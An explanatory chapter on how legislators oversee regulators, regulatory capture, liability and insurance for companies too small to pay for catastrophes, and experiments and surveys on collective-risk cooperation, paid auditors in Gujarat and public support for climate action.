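Legislators who pass a safety law have to check on the agency that carries it out. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways to do this. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves through hearings, audits and office visits. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups access to information, a right to comment on proposed rules and a right to sue, so that those groups can find problems and complain about them.

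The US Congress conducted few patrols, or routine reviews of agency decisions, and critics had taken this as a sign that it neglected oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that alarms, which are complaints from people affected by those decisions, serve legislators better. A patrol takes hours of a legislator's time and mostly examines decisions that nobody objects to. Responding to an alarm lets the legislator help voters and earn their gratitude. Alarms may also catch more violations, since thousands of affected people can watch an agency more closely than a committee can.

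An alarm works only if somebody notices the problem, knows which agency to blame and can get a legislator's attention. A company that has to install an expensive valve meets all three conditions the day the rule comes out. People living next to a plant without the valve may meet none of them until there is an accident. Legislators who rely on alarms will therefore hear complaints about excessive regulation long before complaints about lax regulation, and may honestly conclude that the agency is too strict.

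If the first alarm is the catastrophe, waiting for complaints amounts to having no oversight. With a 1 per cent yearly risk, an agency could neglect its duties for 69 years and still have an even chance of not being caught. Legislators can create earlier alarms, for instance by making companies report near misses and by protecting employees who speak up. This helps when a technology's big accidents start as small ones, but if there are no small accidents, legislators have to rely on patrols, meaning routine inspections. Patrols cost money even in years without accidents, and the inspectors are agents too, with a reason to be lenient if the companies they inspect choose and pay them.

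### Capture, and how to recognise it

An agency may also fail because it has come to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation, because a government can restrict entry, hold prices up and hamper substitutes. Politicians supply these favours in exchange for votes and money. A rule that costs ten million households $1 each and gives five companies $2 million each will have five determined supporters and hardly any opponents, which is Olson's theory of groups applied to law-making. Barro drew on Stigler's work to argue that a politician's earnings from loopholes and favourable laws depend on how concentrated the winners and losers are.

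Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why an industry seldom gets everything it wants from regulation. A small cut from the price that maximizes an industry's profit costs the industry almost nothing, but saves consumers money on everything they buy from it. A politician who wants support from both sides will therefore always make that cut, and will settle on a price between the one the industry prefers and the one consumers prefer. By the same reasoning, a politician would set a safety standard that is weaker than a fully informed public would want but stricter than the industry would choose.

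Neither theory explains how an agency can favour an industry against legislators' wishes. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), explain this with a model of hidden information, in which the agency sometimes learns that a company's costs are lower than it claims. The company profits if the legislature never finds out, so it will offer the agency's staff something, perhaps a future job, to keep quiet. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for what it reports, or by changing the company's contract so that the company gains less from secrecy.

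Safety inspection fits the model closely. If an inspector's report would force a company to spend $200 million, the company gains up to that much from the inspector's silence, and no civil service can pay a bonus to match. Reducing the company's gain from silence looks more promising, for example by fining it heavily for faults it knew about and concealed.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people allege capture much more often than they show it. A weak rule doesn't prove capture, because the agency may have lacked money or information, the legislature may have asked for a weak rule, or the industry may have had the better argument. Carpenter proposed that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry deliberately caused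 the shift. Few accusations meet this standard. The history of American airlines is also hard to explain with the simpler versions of capture theory. Their regulator protected them from competition for decades, much as Stigler would predict, but Congress abolished that protection in 1978 even though most of the large airlines had opposed the change.

A bigger budget would help an agency that is merely short of inspectors, but might be wasted on one that serves the industry it regulates.

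### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Liability seems to avoid many of these difficulties, since a company that must pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them even if no inspector visits. But nobody can collect more than the company has. Lawyers call a party that can't pay its debts in full "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how much care such a party takes under different legal rules.

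Suppose a company can spend $200 million this year to reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This lowers society's expected loss by $500 million, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But a company worth $10 billion can lose no more than $10 billion. Its expected liability falls only from $100 million to $50 million, so its owners would not spend $200 million on the precaution. Only a company worth at least $40 billion would take it in its own interest.

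The table shows how much the company would expect to save by taking the precaution under different arrangements. The company takes the precaution only if this saving is more than $200 million.

| Arrangement | Expected saving |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, company worth $10 billion | $50 million |
| Negligence rule, same company | $100 million |
| Full insurance, insurer can check precautions | $500 million |
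| Full insurance, insurer cannot check them | nothing |
| Twenty companies share every loss equally | $25 million |
| Liability capped at $16 billion, company able to pay it | $80 million |

The negligence rule does better than strict liability here because a company that takes the precaution owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. The precaution therefore saves it the whole $100 million of expected liability instead of half. A company worth between $20 billion and $40 billion would take the precaution under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. Shavell proved a general version of this result for care that takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite ranking when care costs money.

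If an accident ruins a company, the money it spent on care would otherwise have gone to its victims, so care is in effect cheaper. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, noted that this matters less the rarer the accident. If the chance of an accident is 0.5 per cent, the effect reduces the cost of a $200 million precaution by only $1 million. A more serious drawback of the negligence rule is that courts have to know which precautions a careful company would have taken, and with a new technology they may not.

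### Compulsory insurance

Few companies in this position would buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $1 billion a year, and $900 million of that would pay for losses that otherwise fall on the victims. If the law requires full cover and the insurer can check whether the company has taken the precaution, the premium drops to $500 million once it has. The company then spends $200 million to save $500 million. It also has to consider whether its business should exist if it can't afford the premium.

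If the insurer can't check how careful the company is, being careful doesn't lower the premium. Insurance then gives the company less reason to be careful than it had when it was uninsured and its own $10 billion was at stake. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that has to insure its nuclear plant for $1 billion. An insurer can easily verify that the plant has a certain safety device but may be unable to tell how well the utility trains its operators, so the utility may skimp on training.

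Where insurers can't observe how careful companies are, it may be better to admit only companies with substantial assets. In the example, a minimum of $40 billion would be enough. But Shavell found that such a rule also excludes companies whose activities are worth more than the harm they can be expected to cause, so the best minimum is always below the full harm. The rule would also leave the industry to a few very large companies, which would be easier to inspect but also better at lobbying.

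Insurers also have limited assets. An insurer with $30 billion can't honour a $100 billion policy in full, and unless it shares the risk with others, it will treat the last $70 billion much as the company did. It also needs some idea of how likely losses are and how large they could be. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reports that large insurers are trying out policies covering false statements by AI chatbots, where the victims are easy to identify and the losses easy to count. For possible AI catastrophes, nobody knows the probability or the scale. An insurer can still set a premium, but it can't do much to tie the premium to precautions if it doesn't know which ones work.

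### Pooled funds and nuclear liability

Companies can pool their assets to cover losses that none of them could pay alone. Twenty companies worth $10 billion each could cover a $100 billion accident by paying $5 billion apiece. This helps the victims, but it recreates the free-rider problem by weakening each company's reason to be careful. The $200 million precaution still saves $500 million in expected losses, but the company that pays for it gets only a twentieth of the saving, or $25 million, which is less than it would save without the pool. But the pool as a whole gains more than the precaution costs, so its members have a reason to inspect one another and charge careless members more, as Ostrom's irrigators did.

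The liability rules for nuclear power combine several of these methods. Most nuclear liability laws make a plant's operator strictly liable and direct all claims to it, so that victims don't have to work out which supplier was to blame. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to buy insurance for the first part of any loss. If an accident costs more than that, all the owners contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The insurance and contributions together cover roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what happens beyond that.

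Even a company that had to pay the whole $16 billion itself would save only $80 million by taking the precaution. A company's wealth also limits what it can pay, so removing a legal cap on liability makes little difference if the company is worth less than the cap. Japan's law set no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but claims after the 2011 Fukushima accident far exceeded what the plant's owner could pay, and the government had to keep it solvent.

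American reactor owners inspect one another's plants through an institute they founded in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Shared liability was one reason for these inspections, but the owners' fear that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them may well have mattered more.

Tran considers strict liability, pooled funds and a state backstop as models for AI liability, and asks why taxpayers should cover losses from a private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good. Liability would also be harder to settle across borders. If a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's freely available model and the chatbot gives harmful advice, local courts can probably reach the company that deployed it, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

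AI developers may escape liability even when they are rich enough to pay. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argued in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that they have little incentive to install adequate safeguards because they don't bear the cost of harms spread across a whole society, such as damage to political institutions. Nobody can easily sue over such harms. If victims could prove only a tenth of the $100 billion loss in court, a company worth $100 billion would owe only $10 billion. Taking the precaution would then save it the same $50 million as a company worth $10 billion, so it would also refuse.

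A regulator that knows which precaution is needed can require it, whatever the company is worth. Shavell noted that this still leaves companies too eager to engage in dangerous activities, because a company that obeys the rules doesn't pay for the risk that remains. Suppose the business in the example earns $400 million this year before the cost of the precaution. It spends the required $200 million and expects to pay $50 million for accidents, which leaves it $150 million. Society's expected loss from accidents is $500 million, so society is on average $300 million worse off than if the business had closed.

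## Controlled experiments on shared catastrophes and paid auditors

If the theories of free riding and delegation are right, people will sometimes fail to prevent a disaster they could jointly afford to prevent, and inspectors will go easy on companies that choose and pay them. Researchers have tested both predictions by randomly assigning people or factories to different rules and comparing what they do. Most tests of free riding are games that students play on computers for small sums. A test of paid inspectors ran for two years in working factories in India.

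### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game that many later experimenters have adapted. Six students, anonymous to one another, each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, they each pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account and then see what everyone paid. If the account reaches €120 by the end, they all keep the money they have left. If it doesn't, they lose that money with a probability they have known from the start, which was 90 per cent for some groups, 50 per cent for others and 10 per cent for the rest. Nobody gets a contribution back, because the account pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

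Each player's fair share was €20, or €2 a round. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one of ten when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent.

Failing made sense at 10 per cent, because players in a group that pays nothing keep €36 each on average, compared with €20 if they pay for safety. At 50 per cent the two averages are equal. Players lose much by failing only at 90 per cent, where paying nothing leaves them with €4 on average. Most of the groups that failed there came close to the €120 target, which is worse than not trying, since their members gave up nearly half their money and then probably lost the rest.

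Simple free riding doesn't explain these near misses. A player does best to pay €20 if the other five have each paid €20, and to pay nothing if nobody else pays. That makes the game more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. But players can divide the €120 in many ways, and each can hope to pay €14 while somebody else pays €26.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Players who know the target is exactly €120 have an easier problem than countries do. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested the effects of uncertainty about where a threshold lies and about how much players will lose by crossing it. Groups that knew the threshold's location almost always avoided disaster, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed in groups that didn't know the location.

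The reason is the same as in the ten-country example with a threshold. A player who knows the target can see when one more payment will save everyone's money, and uncertainty about the size of the loss changes little. If the target could lie anywhere in a wide range, one more payment does little to reduce the chance of missing it, so each player does better by holding back. Barrett and Dannenberg found in 2014 that whether groups succeed depends on how wide the range is.

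Uncertainty about the threshold for dangerous climate change may explain why countries would agree on a common climate goal and then act as though they couldn't see the danger. It is easy to agree on a goal, but each country still has a reason to do less than its share of reaching it. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, experimental groups cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold, so speaking of "dangerous" climate change may still have helped negotiators.

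Even when the threshold is uncertain, players know that it exists and what range it falls in, whereas governments have to argue about both. Governments can also trade, threaten one another and sign treaties, which the players can't do, so it isn't obvious whether countries should do better or worse than the students. A success rate of five groups in ten is useful for comparison with rates from the same kind of game, but not as an estimate of humanity's chances.

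### Unequal players and promises

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) added inequality and promises to the game. They recruited 240 students in Magdeburg, divided them into forty groups of six and set the risk of loss at 50 per cent. For the first three rounds, the computer chose everyone's payments. In half the groups, each player paid €2 a round. In the other half, three players paid €4 a round and three paid nothing, which left "poor" players with €28 and "rich" ones with €40. Every group therefore had €36 in its account when players began choosing their own payments. In half the groups of each kind, players could announce on two occasions how much they intended to pay, but these announcements were not binding.

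Without announcements, five of the ten equal groups and two of the ten unequal groups reached €120. With announcements, seven equal groups and six unequal groups did. The samples are small, and even for the larger increase, from two groups to six, chance alone would produce a rise at least that big about one time in twelve.

Five successes in ten is also better than the single success at the same risk in 2008. The forced payments may explain the difference, because players who had already paid €6 could expect to keep only €17 if everyone stopped paying, compared with €20 if they reached the target.

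Announcements can help in this game because a player who trusts the others wants to pay. The students mostly kept their word. After the second announcement, unequal groups promised €32.60 on average and paid €31.80.

The unequal groups also had to decide how to split the remaining €84. If everyone paid €14, the rich would finish with €26 and the poor with €14, which was also the poor players' expected payoff from contributing nothing. So the poor gained from cooperating only if the rich paid more. The rich did pay more in successful groups, where rich and poor contributed about €20 each over the whole game. In failing groups, the rich contributed €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Rich players in successful groups also contributed more in the first free round, an average of €3.17 against €2.06 in failing groups. Tavoni and colleagues infer that rich countries should move first. That seems plausible,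 but the experimenters didn't assign generosity at random, and groups with generous rich members may have had more cooperative poor members too.

Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players agreed that the rich should contribute more, compared with 62 per cent of the rich. The computer had assigned the students to be rich or poor, so self-interest evidently shaped their views of fairness.

Later experiments suggest that neither fairness nor communication is a complete remedy. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* adapts the 2008 game by giving players between €20 and €60 to start with. These unequal resources led to an unfair division of effort. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed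 groups. Communication helped willing players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but it didn't sway committed free riders.

### Benefits for people who come later

In the games so far, the people who pay also benefit. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1995 that climate policy is different, because the living pay and later generations get most of the benefit. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) describes an experiment in which Jennifer Jacquet, Milinski and colleagues tested the effect of delay. Players again had €40 and ten rounds, and groups that raised €120 secured a reward of €45 per player. Some groups would get the reward the next day, others would get it seven weeks later, and for the rest the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees.

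When the reward came the next day, seven of ten groups reached the target, and the average raised across all ten was €108. When the reward came seven weeks later, four of ten reached it, and the average was €83. When the reward was oak trees, none of the eleven groups reached it, and the average was €57.

With so few groups, chance could easily explain the gap between seven and four. The oak-tree result is much clearer, but a selfish player gained nothing from reaching the target, so it isn't a failure of coordination. Milinski called the result "a disaster", but students still gave up nearly a quarter of their money for advertisements and trees.

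Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), looked for rules that would make generosity towards future generations more effective. In their game, five players share a pool of 100 units and each takes between 0 and 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80 per cent chance of another. A player who takes only 10 units, an equal share of the limit, gives up half of what they could have taken and gets nothing in return.

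When players chose freely, 68 per cent of them took 10 units or fewer, but this wasn't enough to keep most pools full. Eighteen of the twenty pools went on to a second group, but only four of these had refilled, and no group after the third inherited a full pool. A single player who takes 20 while the other four take 10 each brings the total to 60 and ruins the pool for every later group.

The researchers then tried a vote. Each of the five players proposed an amount, and all received the median proposal. All twenty pools survived until their games ended.

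The vote made such a difference partly because it required only a majority of each group to hold back, rather than all five members. If 68 per cent of people are willing to hold back, a random group of five consists entirely of such people only about 15 per cent of the time, but they form a majority 81 per cent of the time. The vote also raised the share who held back to 88 per cent, which increases the chance of a majority to almost 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues attribute the rise to conditional cooperators, who no longer had to fear that others would exhaust the pool even if they held back themselves.

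Voting worked less well, though still far better than free choice, when the researchers lowered the amount a group could safely take. Each 10-unit reduction cut a pool's chance of surviving by about 15 percentage points. Voting failed in another version, where the median vote bound three players and the other two took what they liked. In simulations of long runs of the game, based on the players' actual decisions, only 1.5 per cent of pools survived after fifteen groups, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone. The researchers compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which they describe as only partially binding.

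Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, ran a similar game online with 415 people. The safe limit was 40 units, but they told some players only that it lay between 30 and 50. Voting preserved the pool in both cases. Without a vote, players often exhausted it, and knowing the exact limit made little difference. This is compatible with Barrett and Dannenberg's result. In their game, a known threshold gives selfish players a reason to cooperate, and uncertainty removes that reason. Selfish players never have that reason in a game where only later players benefit from cooperation.

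The stakes in these online games are tiny. Balmford and colleagues paid 5 cents a unit, so a player who took a fair share of 8 units instead of 20 gave up 60 cents. They note that stakes of this size are usual in online research and that earlier studies found that the size of the stakes matters little. But one of the studies they cite is about stakes of $1, which is poor evidence of how people would vote on policies that affect their heating bills. The students who were offered oak trees had to give up €20 each to reach their target, and no group reached it. The games differ in other ways too, but people who give up 60 cents for strangers may not be willing to give up larger sums.

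### Elected representatives

Countries send representatives to climate talks. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) tested what difference this makes. The experiment involved 630 students from five German universities and a 90 per cent risk of loss. Some students played in groups of six, as in 2008, and others in groups of eighteen with a target of €360. The rest also played in groups of eighteen, but divided into six "countries" of three, each with one representative who decided what all three would pay. Every group played three games. The computer chose the first representatives at random, and the countries could re-elect or replace them after each of the first two games.

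| Groups that reached the target, out of 15 | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six players | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Eighteen players | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Fifteen groups are too few to support strong conclusions from these differences. The amounts players paid are better evidence. Over the three games, representatives paid significantly less, relative to the target, than players in groups of six who decided for themselves. The gap had already appeared in the first game, before any election, when the only difference was that representatives were spending two other people's money as well as their own while those people watched.

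Elections didn't correct this. After the first game, re-elected representatives had paid less than those voted out, though the difference was no longer clear after the second. Students who wrote that they would pay less than their share gave 71 per cent of their votes to candidates who promised the same, and students who promised to be fair gave 79 per cent of theirs to candidates who also promised to be fair. Elected representatives largely kept their promises.

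The experiment therefore showed hardly any agency loss. The representatives served their voters faithfully, and other countries bore some of the cost. But the design left little room for agency loss, because everyone could see every payment and each representative got the same third of the country's remaining money as the other two members. The student politicians also had no party, donors or prospect of a job with a company they had favoured, so we can't infer from the game how common the self-serving politicians of Barro's model are.

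Milinski and colleagues describe the selfish players as extortioners, who pay less than their share in a way that makes it worthwhile for the others to cover the difference. They report that fair players did cover it in 73 of the 135 games. But any group that reaches its target despite a selfish member has by definition covered that member's shortfall, so this figure is almost the same as the success rate. Better evidence is that fair players paid more from one game to the next and selfish players didn't. Milinski and colleagues also suggest that extortion helps to prevent climate change. However, only one of the 135 games had no selfish players, which left almost no basis for comparison, and the fair players may simply have learned from earlier failures.

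### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had far more opportunity to mislead the people who relied on them. Since 1996, factories likely to cause heavy pollution have had to send the state's pollution regulator an audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Under strict rules, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could stay with the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, which means many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator hardly looked at the reports. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up, but they lost.

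Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, persuaded the regulator to try a different system. Their sample was 473 factories, most of them textile plants, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 of the factories followed new rules, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
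- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees an audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

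The researchers also arranged repeat readings at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates (fine dust and soot), auditors had reported only 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the law.

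The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the rules had not just attracted more honest auditors.

Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own measurements and found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at these factories than at those under the old rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the gap. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the weight of the highest readings, though they give good reasons to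 think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions but often remained over the limit. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those slightly above it had much less to fear from an honest audit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories. Without that threat, better audits would probably have given the regulator more accurate information without reducing pollution.

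The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but every auditor under the new rules switched to it at the same time, with no randomized comparison group. The researchers also had to raise the money for the central fund. A government that copied the scheme would need to tax the factories or find the money elsewhere, and the factories would probably lobby against it.

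These auditors were working professionals, so the usual doubts about experiments on students playing for small sums don't apply. But the scheme depends on a second engineer being able to repeat the reading, typically ten days later, with the same kind of instrument. A repeat visit to a chemical plant could likewise catch an inspector who never tested the pressure valves. It would help much less against an inspector who tested everything on the list but played down a danger that nobody knows how to measure.

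## Surveys and election studies of what voters want and reward

In the 2016 experiment with elected representatives, students who planned to pay less than their share mostly voted for candidates who promised to do the same. If real voters are like them, a government that leaves climate policy to other countries is doing what its citizens want. But something other than voters' wishes must explain inaction if voters want their country to act regardless of what others do.

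### Do citizens wait for other countries?

Most people say they want action on climate change regardless of what other countries do. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analysed two polls from the run-up to the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009. One asked people in the United States and twelve European countries whether their side should do as much as it can "even if others do less", or only as much as others do. On average, 79 per cent chose the first answer, ranging from 61 per cent in Turkey to 92 per cent in Portugal. The other asked people in sixteen countries, most of them developing, what their own country should do if the rest of the world reached an agreement and what it should do if the rest of the world didn't. In that poll, 86 per cent wanted action in both cases, 8 per cent only if others agreed, 3 per cent only if others failed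 to agree, and 4 per cent in neither case.

These questions made it easy to sound generous, because the phrase "as much as it can" didn't mention a cost. Tingley and Tomz checked whether people assumed action would be free. In the sixteen-country poll, the 60 per cent who thought energy prices would have to rise supported unconditional action at least as strongly as everyone else. But this check is weak, because people who already favour strong action may also be more willing to admit that it costs money.

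Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans, recruited online, how the United States should respond if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100 (the United States should use a lot more) to 100 (a lot less). The average was 53 if other countries didn't change their use, 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. It didn't fall if other countries burned more. When foreign use rose slightly, 7 per cent of respondents wanted the United States to do less about emissions, but 9 per cent wanted it to do more to compensate. More than half the sample were Democrats, though Republicans showed the same pattern.

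In this sample, 55 per cent gave the same answer whatever other countries did. That alone doesn't rule out free riding, because a selfish country in the ten-country example also abates 1 unit whatever the others do. The better evidence against free riding is that most of these people, 43 per cent of the sample, wanted the United States to cut its use of fossil fuels in every case, including 35 per cent who wanted a large cut. A further 23 per cent of the sample were consistent conditional cooperators.

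Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, ran a different kind of experiment, in which other countries played a bigger part. They surveyed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about hypothetical treaties. Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, reports that raising the number of members from 20 to 80 increased support by about 15 percentage points. Independent monitoring and penalties for countries that missed their targets also increased support. Doubling the average cost to households, from 0.5 to 1 per cent of GDP, reduced support by 10 points. Changes in design turned majority opposition into majority support in the three European countries and raised support in the United States from 29 to 47 per cent.

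The two sets of results are compatible. Somebody can prefer a treaty with 80 members because it would do more for the climate, and still want their own country to cut emissions if only 20 sign. Tingley and Tomz reanalysed the treaty data and found that people preferred wide membership by about the same margin whether the treaty would cost their household a little or a lot. If the preference came from a fear of paying while others didn't, we would expect it to be stronger when the household cost was higher.

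Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, came closer to testing the fear directly. They asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom whether they approved of a carbon tax in their own country. Approval was 53 per cent when the question described the country as acting alone and 59 per cent when it mentioned that other major economies were introducing the tax too.

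People might like joint action because it is fairer or because it works better. To separate the two, the researchers told some respondents that experts expected the tax to prevent most of the damage from climate change, and others that it would prevent only a little. Joint action added almost nothing to support among those told it would prevent only a little, which suggests that effectiveness mattered. But it still added about five points among those told it would prevent most of the damage, so effectiveness can't be the whole explanation.

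A second experiment, which included Americans, varied what climate policy would cost households at home and abroad. Very high costs at home, around 2.5 per cent of GDP, reduced support by 25 points when other countries paid very little and by 21 points when they also paid very high costs. Reciprocity therefore made people only slightly more tolerant of high costs. People also disliked high costs for foreigners, about a third as much as high costs for themselves, whereas pure free riders would want foreigners to pay more.

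### Conditional promises

Many governments promise some emission cuts outright and further cuts only if other countries act or send money. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) tested how the public responds to such offers. They ran three experiments in October 2021 with more than 10,000 people in ten countries, including China, India, the United States, Brazil and South Africa. The respondents came from commercial online panels, which in India reached only English speakers.

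In the first experiment, people read that countries would need to cut emissions by an average of 30 per cent by 2030, and said how much their own country should promise. They later answered again after reading about a foreign pledge set relative to their first answer. Someone who had said 40 per cent might read that China had pledged 30, 40 or 50 per cent unconditionally, or 40 per cent plus another 10 if others did the same. Only an unconditional pledge above the person's own figure raised the cut they wanted at home, and the increase was small.

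People wanted a smaller cut when a foreign pledge was below their own figure than when it matched. This fits poorly with Aklin and colleagues' conclusion that the public cares little about what other countries do. It also differs from the findings of Tingley and Tomz and of several other experiments that Aklin and colleagues cite, including surveys of about 3,000 people each in China and the United States. One possible reason is that the question in Aklin and colleagues' survey gave people a percentage to compare with their own, and people who are unsure of a number tend to move towards any number they see.

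The second experiment asked people which of two developing countries should get climate aid first. Respondents favoured countries that promised large emissions cuts unconditionally. Support for sending aid fell when a country made part of a modest pledge conditional on receiving it, perhaps because people doubted that the country was serious.

In the third, people chose between pledges for their own country. They preferred unconditional pledges when the cuts were modest, but when the total was high they were about five percentage points more likely to support a pledge whose last 10 per cent depended on what other countries did. People seem willing to do what they regard as their country's share, but want other countries to act too if they are asked to do more.

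That willingness poses a problem for the theory of repeated games, in which countries cooperate because they expect others to pollute more if they cheat. Tingley and Tomz described a country that had said it would use less fossil fuel and then used far more. Only 3 per cent of their respondents wanted the United States to burn more in response, so carrying out such a threat would have little public support. Far more people wanted to criticise the country publicly (48 per cent) or cut off trade with it (37 per cent). When the country had broken a treaty and not just its word, these figures rose to 59 and 51 per cent. Trade sanctions hurt the offender more directly than extra pollution does, though the question didn't mention what losing a trading partner would cost Americans.

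### What people say they would pay

In 2021 and 2022 the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Weighted by population, 69 per cent said yes, 6 per cent would give less and 26 per cent would give nothing, while 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. The share who said yes averaged 62 per cent in the richest fifth of countries and 78 per cent in the poorest fifth.

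Survey answers about willingness to pay carry some information, even though respondents don't have to pay what they say they would. In an American sample, people who said they would pay 1 per cent of their income every month gave 43 per cent more real money to a climate charity than those who said they wouldn't. This doesn't show that they would actually pay 1 per cent every month.

The poll also asked people to guess how many of their fellow citizens would pay. The average guess was 43 per cent, which was 26 points too low, and people underestimated the share in all 125 countries. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance that they were willing to pay themselves. If the guesses caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise the share of willing people by about 12 points. But people commonly assume that others are like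 themselves, so much of the association may arise because their own willingness shapes their guesses. Correcting the guesses would then have a smaller effect.

Survey respondents may exaggerate their support for a policy to look good. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment, which asks people only how many policies on a list they support, so that nobody has to reveal their view of any one. They used this method in the United States and four European countries to study support for a global carbon price that would fund a basic income for everyone in the world, and found no sign that respondents had exaggerated. This makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but it doesn't show whether people would still support the policy once they were paying for it and an opposition party was campaigning against it.

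People's answers depend heavily on what a policy costs and who bears that cost. Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Climate Change*, surveyed more than 40,000 people in twenty countries and found that support depended mainly on whether people thought a policy would reduce emissions and how they thought it would affect poorer households and their own. Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017), in *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*, found that workers in polluting industries were about 7 points less supportive of international climate cooperation than other workers.

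Referendums are a more realistic test of what voters want, because voters know they may have to pay. In June 2021, 51.6 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have made heating fuel, petrol and flights more expensive. Two years later, 59 per cent approved a law that committed the country to net-zero emissions by 2050 and offered subsidies for new heating systems instead of new taxes. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, both by wide margins. In 2024, however, about 62 per cent voted to keep a carbon market that the state legislature had since set up. Voters may be more willing to keep a carbon price they already pay than to accept a new one.

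None of this looks much like free riding on other countries. Swiss voters knew in both 2021 and 2023 that other countries might not follow, and the biggest change between the two votes was how much the proposed law would cost them.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Voters can want protection and still fail to reward the politicians who provide it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

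Free riding among countries can't explain this neglect, because the floods and storms hit the United States and preparation would have protected almost no one elsewhere. The result fits the incentives of politicians, who have little electoral reason to prepare for a disaster that is unlikely to happen before the next election.

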